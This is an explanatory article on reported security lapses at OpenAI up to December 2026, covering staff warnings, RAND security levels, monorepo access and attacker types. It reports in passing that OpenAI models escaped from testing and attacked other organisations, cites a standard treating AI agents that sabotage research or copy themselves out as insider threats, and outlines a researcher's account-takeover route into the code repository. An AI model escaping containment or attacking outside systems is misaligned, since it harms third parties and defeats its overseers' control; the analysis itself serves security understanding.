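# The Warnings of OpenAI Staff About Security Lapses, Reported in November 2026

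## What an AI company has to protect, and from whom

On 3 November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some of these employees left talks with management believing it cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security (carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

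The complaints are about operational security, meaning the everyday practices that keep sensitive information from people who should not have it: access rules, building security, staff habits. To judge them, a reader needs some idea of what a frontier lab holds that is worth stealing. (A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.)

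### The assets

The most obvious target is the file that holds an AI model's weights, a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that determines how the model behaves. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. They still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). They also need the model's architecture, its structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. They can then use the model without monitoring or restrictions, and the owner cannot take it back. According to RAND, this had already happened to at least one, and arguably two, of the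 most capable models of their time.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, includes techniques for the main training run, for improving a model afterward, and for making the finished model run faster or give better answers. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of this progress could, in principle, get the same results with about a third of the computing power (1/2^(12/8) ≈ 0.35).

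This thief still needs chips, data and good engineers to turn what they took into a working model, or a buyer who has them. But the knowledge stays useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that improves a model using people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the method before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

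Source code contains a company's know-how in a form that computers can run. A full training system can take tens of thousands of lines, and a thief with a copy does not have to rebuild it from a description. An attacker can also use the code to find weaknesses in the company's software. If programmers have carelessly left passwords or access keys in it, the attacker can use those to get into other systems.

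Research documents include experiment reports, design notes and long threads in the company chat. Code mostly shows what a lab ended up doing, while these documents also show what it tried first and why it abandoned those approaches. A competitor who obtained them could avoid repeating the failed experiments.

Executives' plans are also useful to rivals and foreign governments, though they look minor next to these. A rival that knows a launch date can reschedule its own launch. A foreign government that knows who is coming to a meeting, and what they want from it, can prepare or decide whom to approach privately. According to a court filing that AsiaOne describes, the OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026 had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

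Theft of user data mainly harms people outside the company, unlike theft of the company's other assets. People tell chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their employers' business, and a thief could use these conversations for blackmail, fraud or convincing fake emails.

### Why weights and know-how need different defences

Model weights are easier to protect because the files are so large. The think tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation. A lab can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, let staff use them only through software that does not hand out copies, and install hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the file were two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, exfiltration (copying data out of an organisation without permission) would take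 about 23 days of continuous transfer, which gives the defenders a good chance of noticing.

The same cap does not protect a secret that fits into a few lines of text. Participants in a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore added six routes of attack to the 2024 framework. These include former employees, conversations that draw a secret out of someone, surveillance inside and outside the building, and looking over someone's shoulder. Know-how such as a training recipe may also exist as code, as a document and in the heads of the people who wrote it, so securing one of the three leaves the other two exposed.

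A lab can reasonably protect the two to different standards, and strong protection for its weights says little about how safe its know-how is.

### The attackers

Lone hackers range from hobbyists who try the same trick on thousands of targets to skilled professionals with a few weeks to spare. They rarely have the means to break into a well-defended target, but they may not need them. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several methods as feasible even for the weakest attackers, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking staff, all of which rely on the defender's mistakes.

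Criminal groups have more people and more patience, and they usually want money. They do not always need new techniques. RAND cites SamSam, a program whose makers used it to lock victims' files and demand payment. Between 2015 and 2018, the makers attacked outdated systems through flaws that researchers had identified by 2012. By 2018 they had reportedly earned $5.9 million.

Rivals trying to catch up can pay for industrial espionage, get a departing employee to talk, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires no break-in. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported on a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA about large-scale efforts from China to distill American models. In such cases it is hard to distinguish a rival company from a state.

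States have the most resources, and they can combine hacking with wiretaps, burglary and recruited spies. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies alone carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a known theft from OpenAI by a foreign government is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

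Insiders already have access that other attackers must work to gain. The term insider threat covers employees who misuse legitimate access and outsiders who bribe, coerce or impersonate them. A state can also get its own candidate hired. A newer kind of insider is the AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, often inside the company's own systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classifies models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's systems as a distinct form of insider threat, though the draft does not yet contain measures aimed specifically at this threat.

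### Four practices

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. A hotel key card, for example, opens the guest's room and perhaps the gym, and stops working at checkout. RAND recommends least privilege even for a lab that only wants to keep amateurs out.

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that people on one project cannot see another. An exam board does this when it gives each examiner one part of the paper, so that no single examiner can leak all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting know-how. Their scheme begins with an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. It then adds named compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and at the highest level no one may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.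 These restrictions can hinder research, since AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

Logging means recording who opened or copied what. A log that nobody reads helps only after a theft, so RAND's stricter levels add people and software to watch the records for odd behaviour, and later add hardware to protect the records from tampering.

A security review is a search for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The company's own staff do the simplest kind. RAND then calls for outside reviewers, and after that for red-teaming, in which the company hires skilled people to attack it. At the stricter levels, those people see the designs and the code, and they also test what a disloyal employee could do.

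### RAND's security levels

People who discuss the security of frontier labs now mostly use a scale from the 2024 RAND report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff at frontier labs, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a lab could withstand. Each level includes everything below it.

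| Level | Attacker it should stop | That attacker's means, roughly | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Least privilege, access logs, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
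| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

RAND defines the highest levels more cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its row, but RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. In 2024 it also judged SL5 to be "currently not possible". The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed considerably about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people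 should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND offered the levels as planning benchmarks, not as a certification for labs.

Others have since built on the scale. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level. The draft lists security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and they start with the requirements that take longest to meet, such as special buildings and secure chips. On 20 July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended all five levels to algorithmic secrets. The agenda for a workshop that month at NIST, the US standards institute, listed talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on the task force's work (NIST, 2026).

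Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises the latest use of the scale, a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below it. These are second-hand accounts of anonymous sources, so the exact level is uncertain, but by either account neither company could reliably keep out a capable state. The difference between "at" and "just below" matters because level 3 is the first that RAND designed with insiders in mind.

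### OpenAI from 2022 to December 2026

- Late 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT. Some employees have already raised security concerns by then, according to Reuters.
- 2023: An intruder breaks into OpenAI, and an employee sends the board a memo about security.
- 2024 to 2026: Outsiders carry out further intrusions.
- August 2026: Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moves a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.
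- 29 September 2026: The New York Times reports, in an article that also ran as The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), that two employees had warned executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations.
- 13 October 2026: The US Justice Department announces the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.
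- 2 November 2026: OpenAI announces that outside researchers will join a new "security sprint", a day before the Reuters report, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) recounts.
- 3 November 2026: Reuters publishes its report on the staff warnings.
- 4 December 2026: The Financial Times reports that security reviews found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers.

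## The November 2026 report and how strong its evidence is

When OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, some former employees were not surprised. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) begins with their reaction, then goes back to before ChatGPT. Most of the article relies on five people identified only as "familiar with the matter". Some claims have fewer sources, and OpenAI responded to some claims more directly than to others.

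| Claim | Who told Reuters | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Some employees raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 | Five people | No direct reply |
| Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board | The same five | No direct reply |
| Some came away concluding that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals like Google and Anthropic | The same five | It invests heavily in security |
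| Controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information with relative ease | The same five, giving the employees' argument | It invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states |
| Anyone with access to the code could see details of many unrelated projects | The same five | Much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories, and the main one does not hold the model weights |
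| OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack | The same five | It has restricted access to sensitive work (one of the five agrees) |
| Researchers changed internal tools without regular security reviews | Three people | It now reviews internal tools regularly |
| OpenAI has begun to change its approach | Two people, and one of them for the transfer of engineers | Its recent actions show the security programme working |

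The figure of three sources for the internal tools comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters article. The other counts are in AsiaOne's copy of that article.

Five people told Reuters that some employees thought management put speed first. Some of the five may have held that opinion themselves, but reporting an opinion is weaker evidence than having seen management choose speed over security.

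### Research documents on GitHub and Slack

According to the five people, some employees worried that a motivated outsider could find crucial information in the research documents OpenAI kept on GitHub, a service where programmers store code and work on it together, and Slack, a workplace chat program.

An outsider could do this by taking over an employee's account, without breaking into OpenAI's servers. Whoever controls the account can usually search everything that employee can read, so the damage depends on how much access each employee has. Research notes are also easier to use than code. A write-up of an experiment may give the result in the first paragraph, while a thief with a copy of a training program has to figure out which of its thousands of lines matter.

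OpenAI's reply that it has restricted access to sensitive work is more credible because one of the five sources said the same. Some of the restrictions also seem to be more than a year old. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted code, data and even conversations between teams on key projects such as o1, a model developed in 2024. The complaint about GitHub and Slack is therefore mostly about the past, and AsiaOne's copy of the article presents it that way. It is unclear when the restrictions began, which documents OpenAI counts as sensitive, and how many people had already read or copied the older ones.

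### Internal tools without regular reviews

According to Radar Digital, the three sources said that researchers' changes to the tools for testing AI systems did not always go through regular security reviews. EconoTimes summarised the same part of the article slightly differently, writing that OpenAI did not regularly review the environments in which it tests models.

A company could do one kind of review without the other. Suppose a researcher hurrying to finish a test connects the test program to the internet and forgets to disconnect it. Someone who has to approve each change may catch this the same day, and someone who inspects the whole environment every few months may catch it at the next inspection. If nobody does either, the connection stays open until someone happens to notice it.

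Testing environments matter more than most internal software, because OpenAI runs new models in them and tests the models' hacking abilities there. Both outsiders and the model being tested can exploit a weakness in these environments. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face.

In its technical report on that attack, OpenAI included regular automated security testing in its plan for protecting its research systems. In a separate statement, it announced more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI may have had none of these measures before, or it may have had some and found them too weak. Its promises make the three sources' account more believable but don't prove it.

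OpenAI told Reuters that its internal tools now get regular reviews. This addresses the criticism as of November 2026 but leaves open what happened in the years before.

### OpenAI's statement

Reuters asked OpenAI about the employees' concerns and their view that management had not acted on them. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore invests heavily in security. According to AsiaOne, Widmann added, "The actions we've taken recently show that programme doing its job". Widmann said OpenAI would keep strengthening its defences as technology and threats evolve.

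Widmann neither confirmed nor denied that employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT, that the board had heard them, or that management had put speed first. Heavy investment is compatible with all three claims. Radar Digital took the statement to mean that OpenAI denies neglecting the risks. That is a fair reading of its tone, but the statement contains no explicit denial.

OpenAI's more specific replies, about the code, the documents and the internal tools, mostly describe the present, while the sources mostly describe the past, so both sides could be telling the truth. They come closest to disagreeing over the code. The sources said employees could see sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, and OpenAI said it holds much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. Even these statements are compatible, because OpenAI said "much" and not "all".

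Three weeks later, OpenAI gave the Financial Times almost the same sentence about taking the protection of its "technology, data and people" seriously (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). This seems to be the company's standard line, so it is weak evidence about these particular complaints.

OpenAI had been more direct in 2024. After Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, publicly criticised its security, the spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised while working there. According to Cyber Daily, she also said that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. Widmann's reply neither confirmed that employees had raised concerns nor disputed the accuracy of the criticism.

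Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". This may well be true, and it does not conflict with the Reuters report, because employees can complain about a security programme that exists. The people a company hires to look for weaknesses are among the most likely to complain.

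### What five anonymous people can establish

Reuters's reporters know who the five sources are and could judge whether each was in a position to know, but readers can't. The phrase "familiar with the matter" could describe a current engineer, someone who left years ago, or an adviser who heard about the complaints from others. The sources may have spoken out of concern, out of resentment, or because they now work for a competitor.

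The five staff members' evidence is strongest on what anyone inside OpenAI could see, such as where the company keeps its code and where researchers post their notes. Five people are unlikely to be wrong about this, and OpenAI took it for granted in its reply that the shared repository exists. They are less reliable on what leaders cared about, because an employee can report what an executive said in a meeting and what happened afterward but has to guess at the reasons. How easily a foreign government could have obtained OpenAI's secrets is a technical question, and a test would be much better evidence than five people's opinions.

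The strength of the evidence also depends on how the five people know about the warnings. Reuters has five observations if each of them raised a concern or sat in a meeting where someone else did, but something closer to one if only one of them did and told the other four. No public information shows which is nearer the truth.

Accounts from five people cannot show how common the complaints were. Employees who thought OpenAI's security was fine had little reason to talk to a reporter. Reuters wrote only that "some" staff had raised concerns, which its evidence supports.

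Two of the anonymous sources said OpenAI was changing its approach, and one said it had restricted access to sensitive work. People who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left this out, so the sources deserve somewhat more trust than their anonymity would suggest.

The claim with the thinnest sourcing, that a quarter of the production engineers were moved to security work, also roughly matches OpenAI's own statements. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in its previous "security sprint", a concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says more than 250 people took part in a recent sprint. The claim and OpenAI's statements may describe the same event, although "production" and "product" engineers are not necessarily the same people, and joining a sprint is a smaller commitment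 than a transfer.

### What is missing

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of precise dates. "Before ChatGPT" could mean a month before its launch or several years. The article also combines complaints from different periods, and at least one probably came after the launch. Some employees thought management was preoccupied with keeping up with Anthropic, which did not release its first chatbot until March 2023. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that every complaint dates from 2022.

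It is also unknown how many warnings there were, how many employees gave them, and whether they put them in writing. The exact wording would help a lot in judging whether OpenAI acted on them. If, for example, an employee wrote that every engineer could open a particular set of research notes but only twenty people needed to, someone could check whether management had then restricted access. If the employee said only that OpenAI should take security more seriously, it would be hard to tell whether anyone had acted on the warning.

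"Top leaders" could mean the chief executive, the head of research, or a vice-president with no authority over security. "The board" is ambiguous too, because OpenAI replaced most of its directors in November 2023, and the new directors may never have learned of a warning their predecessors heard in 2022.

How the board responded is also unknown. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, according to The Star. It is unclear whether the employees' complaints had anything to do with it.

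Emails, board minutes or the results of old security reviews could fill most of these gaps. Reuters cited people rather than documents for the warnings themselves.

### Did employees warn management?

OpenAI staff almost certainly warned about security lapses, at least from 2023 onward, and the evidence for those years does not depend on Reuters. Newser's *OpenAI kept mum after hacker stole its secrets* describes a memo in which Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI technical program manager, told the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI acknowledged his concerns in 2024. That acknowledgement is better evidence than another anonymous source would be, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a warning about itself.

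The New York Times added documentary evidence in September 2026. Its reporters saw messages in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's copy of the article.

None of this covers the period before ChatGPT, for which the five people's accounts are still the only evidence. The subjects also differ. Aschenbrenner wrote about foreign theft and the two employees about monitoring models, while Reuters' sources spoke mainly about how much information staff could see. The memo and the messages make it more plausible that employees also complained about open access to documents, but they are not evidence that anyone did so in 2022.

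Aschenbrenner or the two employees could also be among Reuters' five sources, in which case the newspapers would be relying partly on the same witnesses. This overlap would not weaken the messages or OpenAI's acknowledgement as evidence.

### Could outsiders get in with relative ease?

There is some evidence on this beyond the employees' opinion. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) described how researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used a bug in OpenAI's community forum to reach its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, one of which gave them access to the repository through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The researchers wrote that they could in theory have reached GitHub, Slack and emails too, because people connect these services to ChatGPT and Codex. They proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped,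 without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go.

The Hacktron researchers' work took less time than the several weeks that RAND assumes one capable attacker would spend at its second security level, SL2. A foreign intelligence service could do much more. But the researchers were skilled, and they had help from Anthropic's Claude models, which no attacker had in 2022. As far as anyone has reported, they also did not come close to reaching the model weights.

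Other independent researchers told the New York Times about bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. They had also found weaknesses that would have exposed internal code and users' ChatGPT conversations, according to Business Standard. The bugs that exposed internal communications are directly relevant to the worry about Slack.

These findings and the Financial Times report of December 2026, which put OpenAI at or just below RAND's third level, make "relative ease" a reasonable description of some of OpenAI's systems in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about 2022, when OpenAI had different systems and attackers had weaker tools. They also don't show that every kind of secret was equally exposed.

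### Did management give the warnings too little weight?

Whether management gave the warnings too little weight is harder to settle, because the answer depends on a standard as well as on facts. An employee may be right that management cares more about speed than about security, and the company's security may still be adequate. Most companies care more about their products than about security. Judging management's response requires knowing what the employees asked for, what it would have cost, and how much risk it would have removed.

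According to EconoTimes, Reuters' own sources said that more controls could take up engineers' time, slow down work and complicate OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Reuters also reported that relatively open research helps the companies recruit and encourages creative work. A manager could have taken a warning seriously and still decided that a particular restriction wasn't worth these drawbacks.

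The best evidence against management comes from the New York Times. When the two employees raised concerns about testing, executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security protocols. This case includes a specific warning, a stated reason for not acting on it, and a later failure of the kind the employees had worried about. No case in the Reuters article has all three.

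In an article republished by Business Standard, The New York Times also reported that employees and independent researchers saw this as part of a pattern of OpenAI not prioritising security. The researchers said OpenAI had at first disregarded the bugs they reported. According to a summary in The Straits Times, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint under his own name, but about AI leaders in general, in a post on X that Reuters quoted.

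OpenAI acted on some of the concerns. It had begun separating teams by 2025, and by late 2026 it had assigned many engineers to security. This could mean that management listened, or that it acted too slowly. Widmann's remark about evolving threats suggests another explanation, that measures adequate in 2022 were no longer adequate by 2026.

The Reuters article contains some support for this. OpenAI's main repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI could therefore have become easier to steal from without changing the repository at all. This only partly excuses OpenAI, because it was building those agents and was better placed than almost anyone to foresee the change. If the employees were partly warning about future risks, they were right to do so early.

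The New York Times evidence makes it likely that management gave too little weight to at least one warning in 2026. The public evidence is too thin to judge whether it did the same with the earlier warnings that Reuters reported. The employees' impression is some evidence, especially if several of them formed it separately, but we can't tell whether a refusal was reckless or defensible without knowing what they proposed.

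### Did OpenAI lose secrets as a result?

The Reuters report describes ways someone could have taken information, and employees' fears that someone would. As Radar Digital also noted, these accounts do not by themselves show that the weaknesses caused any leak.

Neither of two known incidents clearly supplies the missing proof. One is the 2023 break-in, in which a hacker stole information from OpenAI. Bourgeois told the New York Times that OpenAI had dealt with that incident, and informed the board, before Aschenbrenner joined the company. If so, the theft cannot have happened because the board ignored Aschenbrenner's memo. It could have happened because management ignored an earlier warning from someone else, but nobody has publicly identified a warning about the system the hacker got into.

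The other is the recording device. The engineer charged was an employee, and according to the court filing he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. This resembles what the five sources worried about, an employee finding information that had little to do with his job. But the documents concerned meetings and trips, not how OpenAI builds its models. The charge is also unproven, and Radar Digital noted that nobody has shown that the practices employees criticised made the incident possible.

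Concluding that OpenAI lost nothing would be just as wrong. The researchers who got into its systems in 2026 reported what they found, but someone else may have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. OpenAI itself may not know whether anything was stolen, because copying a document leaves the original in place, and OpenAI could tell that someone had opened it only if it kept good access records.

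## Broad access to OpenAI's source code

The complaint about source code is easier to check than most of the others because it concerns how OpenAI set up its systems rather than its managers' priorities. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects. According to AsiaOne's copy of the article, they said this let anyone with access to the code see sensitive projects unrelated to their own work.

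A day earlier, OpenAI (2026) had written in an engineering post, *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (Git is the program most developers use to track changes to code), that the monorepo's size and the demands on it had grown at a "staggering pace" over the past year.

The five people's account also fits how the repository worked. When Hacktron's researchers reached it in July 2026, it was on GitHub, where permissions apply to a whole repository, as Plumb explains, and cannot hide individual folders. Anyone who could read the monorepo at that time could therefore read every project in it, though it is uncertain how sensitive those projects were. OpenAI has since moved all work on the monorepo to its own system, Pando, according to Nesbitt (2026) in *This Week in Source Control*. It is unclear whether Pando can restrict reading by folder.

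OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that it keeps some of its code elsewhere and, in Reuters' paraphrase, that the monorepo lacks "critical details" of its models, such as the weights. This could mean that the monorepo contains no critical details, or only that it lacks some of them. If it lacks only some, an engineer could still have found the others there without needing them for work. OpenAI has also tightened access over the years.

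### Why software companies use one repository

Mishra (2026) writes in *Reducing our monorepo size to improve developer velocity* that adding an AI feature at the file-storage company Dropbox often takes small changes to the systems that find information, rank it, check the results and display them. With a monorepo, an engineer can make all these changes in one place.

The fullest public account comes from Google, which has used a single main repository since 1999. According to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), the repository held about two billion lines of code in January 2015, with more than 25,000 developers using it.

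One benefit is that everyone uses the same version of shared libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs reuse. Suppose a program uses two libraries, and both rely on a third that handles dates. If one needs the old version of the date library and the other needs the new one, the program may not work. Google largely avoids this problem because its repository has only one current version of each library, and whoever changes a library can update everything that depends on it at the same time, for example by renaming a function in thousands of files in a single step.

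Engineers can also search the whole codebase. Google's compiler team, which maintains the tools that turn code into running programs, could see how the entire company used each programming language. The team used tests of the entire codebase to adjust settings for Java programs, and the processor time these programs spent clearing unused memory fell by more than half between 2014 and 2015.

Coding agents benefit in the same way. An agent tracing a bug can follow it from an app into a shared library without waiting for access to another repository. This matters more as agents write more of the code. Anthropic, which also has a monorepo, merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Meta's *Branching in a Sapling Monorepo* (2025) describes teams moving code from Git into the company's monorepo.

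OpenAI therefore had good reasons to choose a monorepo, and the choice alone is not evidence of carelessness. But a monorepo lacks the isolation of separate repositories, which limit the damage from a stolen account even if nobody created them for security, because an account that opens one may not open another. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that monorepos are not dangerous on their own. He sees the danger in concentrating so much code where a single account may have broad access to it.

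### Reading, changing and merging code

Someone with the right to read code can view and copy it. The right to change code lets them write a new version and propose it to colleagues, which on GitHub usually means opening a "pull request". The right to merge lets them add a proposed change to the official version, which the company uses to build its products.

A company can grant the rights to read and change code separately. At Google, most developers could read almost any file and propose changes to it, but each folder's owners decided whether to accept them. GitHub also lets companies require reviews and tests before a merge. Such rules make sabotage harder because a thief using one engineer's account cannot add a back door to a product without a second person's approval.

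Rules for merging changes do nothing to keep the code secret. A spy only needs to read it, and once a rival has learned what it contains, the company can't reverse that as it could a bad change. The five sources complained about access to read the code, so OpenAI could have deserved their criticism even if its rules for merging were excellent.

A thief who can propose code changes may be able to run their own program on a company computer and use any passwords stored there, because many companies automatically test proposed changes before anyone has approved them. Avakian advises companies to check whether each account can alter these automated steps or reach stored passwords, as well as which repositories it can read.

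### What someone could learn without the weights

A lab's training code normally contains the model's architecture and the settings for the training run. The code that prepares the data shows which texts the lab discards and how it mixes the rest. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program or person scores the results, so the scoring programs show what the lab rewards. Other code shows how the lab divides a model among thousands of chips, or how it makes answers cheaper to produce. These algorithmic secrets can save a competitor months of experiments, even though nobody can run ChatGPT from its source code alone. It is not publicly known how much of this code OpenAI kept in the monorepo.

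Less valuable code can still be useful to an attacker. By reading the code that detects misuse of ChatGPT, an attacker can learn what it fails to detect. Folder names may reveal unannounced projects.

A repository also keeps old versions. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's figures for its own monorepo, in which the history of the main version took up almost 100 gigabytes and a compressed copy of the current code took up a little over 25. The history can include abandoned experiments and programmers' short notes on why they made each change. If a company moves a sensitive project to a separate repository, the earlier versions remain in the monorepo until someone removes them. OpenAI's reply does not make clear whether it removed the earlier versions of the work it now keeps elsewhere.

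Judging by Anthropic's figures, code is also much easier to carry away than weights. A 25-gigabyte copy fits on a cheap USB stick. At one megabyte per second, the limit in the earlier example, sending it would take about seven hours, compared with 23 days for the two-terabyte weights file. OpenAI's monorepo may be larger or smaller than 25 gigabytes.

### How the number of accounts affects the risk

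Suppose an attacker has a chance p, say 0.1%, of taking over any given account within a year, and what happens to one account doesn't affect the others. With N accounts, the chance that all of them stay safe is (1-p)^N, so the chance that the attacker takes over at least one is 1-(1-p)^N.

This comes to about 86% with 2,000 accounts and about 5% with 50. To reach 5% without taking access away from anyone, the company would have to make each account forty times harder to take over.

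This example uses invented inputs to show how quickly a small risk adds up, and its result is not an estimate of how likely a theft from OpenAI was.

Dividing the code would limit how much an attacker could reach through one account. Suppose the company splits its code into 40 parts and gives a different group of 50 people access to each. It still has 2,000 accounts, so the attacker still has an 86% chance of taking over at least one. But each account now opens only one part, and the chance that any particular part leaks in this way falls to 5%. In practice, engineers work on more than one thing. If each needed four parts, an average of 200 people would have access to each part, and the chance of a leak for a part with 200 accounts would be about 18%.

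The weakest assumption is that accounts are independent, because a single flaw in a company's login system can expose hundreds of them at once. For the same average risk per account, this would make the chance of at least one takeover lower than the formula gives, but a successful attacker would get many accounts together. Attackers also choose their targets, and an engineer known to work on model training is a more attractive target than a new recruit in accounting.

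The model also leaves out employees who copy code on purpose, the accounts that companies give to AI agents and other programs, and break-ins that bypass accounts. It treats every takeover as equally bad, even though a company might notice one within minutes and miss another for a year.

### How AI agents weakened the protection of size

Reuters' suggestion that the monorepo's complexity once put off some attackers is plausible. Google had two billion lines of code in 2015, which would take a person about 63 years to read at one line per second, nonstop. Google's developers needed special search tools because ordinary ones were too slow at that scale. An outsider with a stolen copy would have had no such tools and no colleagues to ask.

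An AI agent can do much of this work. If it is told to find out how a company trains its models, it can search for terms that usually appear in training code, open the files that contain them, see which other files they use, and write a summary in plain English. If a thousand agents each read a hundred lines per second (again an invented figure), they could read Google's two billion lines in under six hours. They would rarely need to read them all, since most of a large company's code has nothing to do with its secrets.

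Large codebases still cause agents some trouble. In its guide to using its coding agent, Claude Code, on large codebases, Anthropic warns that material unrelated to the task can fill up the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. This raises the cost and makes the agent perform worse, so Anthropic recommends limiting the agent to the relevant part of the code. But a thief can do the same, or give each of many agents a different folder, so a codebase's size now mostly adds to the thief's costs.

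Someone who has copied the code can search it on their own computers for as long as they like without the company seeing. An attacker who has only taken over an employee's account may be able to search with the employee's coding agent, which already has access to the code and may have good search tools. Those searches leave records on the company's systems, but they may not look suspicious because coding agents routinely search through code.

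Agents also make code stolen years ago more valuable. If someone copied OpenAI's repository in 2022 but understood little of it, they could have an agent go through it in 2026. Some of the techniques would be out of date or published by then, but probably not all. Restricting access later would not protect code that had already been copied.

### Possible remedies and their costs

Splitting the repository is the simplest remedy to enforce, because GitHub can then control who reads each part. Avakian recommends separating code when different groups of people should be trusted with it, and OpenAI says it already does this for much of its most sensitive work. But engineers then lose some of the benefits of a monorepo. A change that affects two repositories has to be made as two coordinated changes, and teams can end up with different versions of the same library. When Google considered moving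 to Git, its engineers estimated that they would have to divide the main repository into thousands of smaller ones, and they decided against it.

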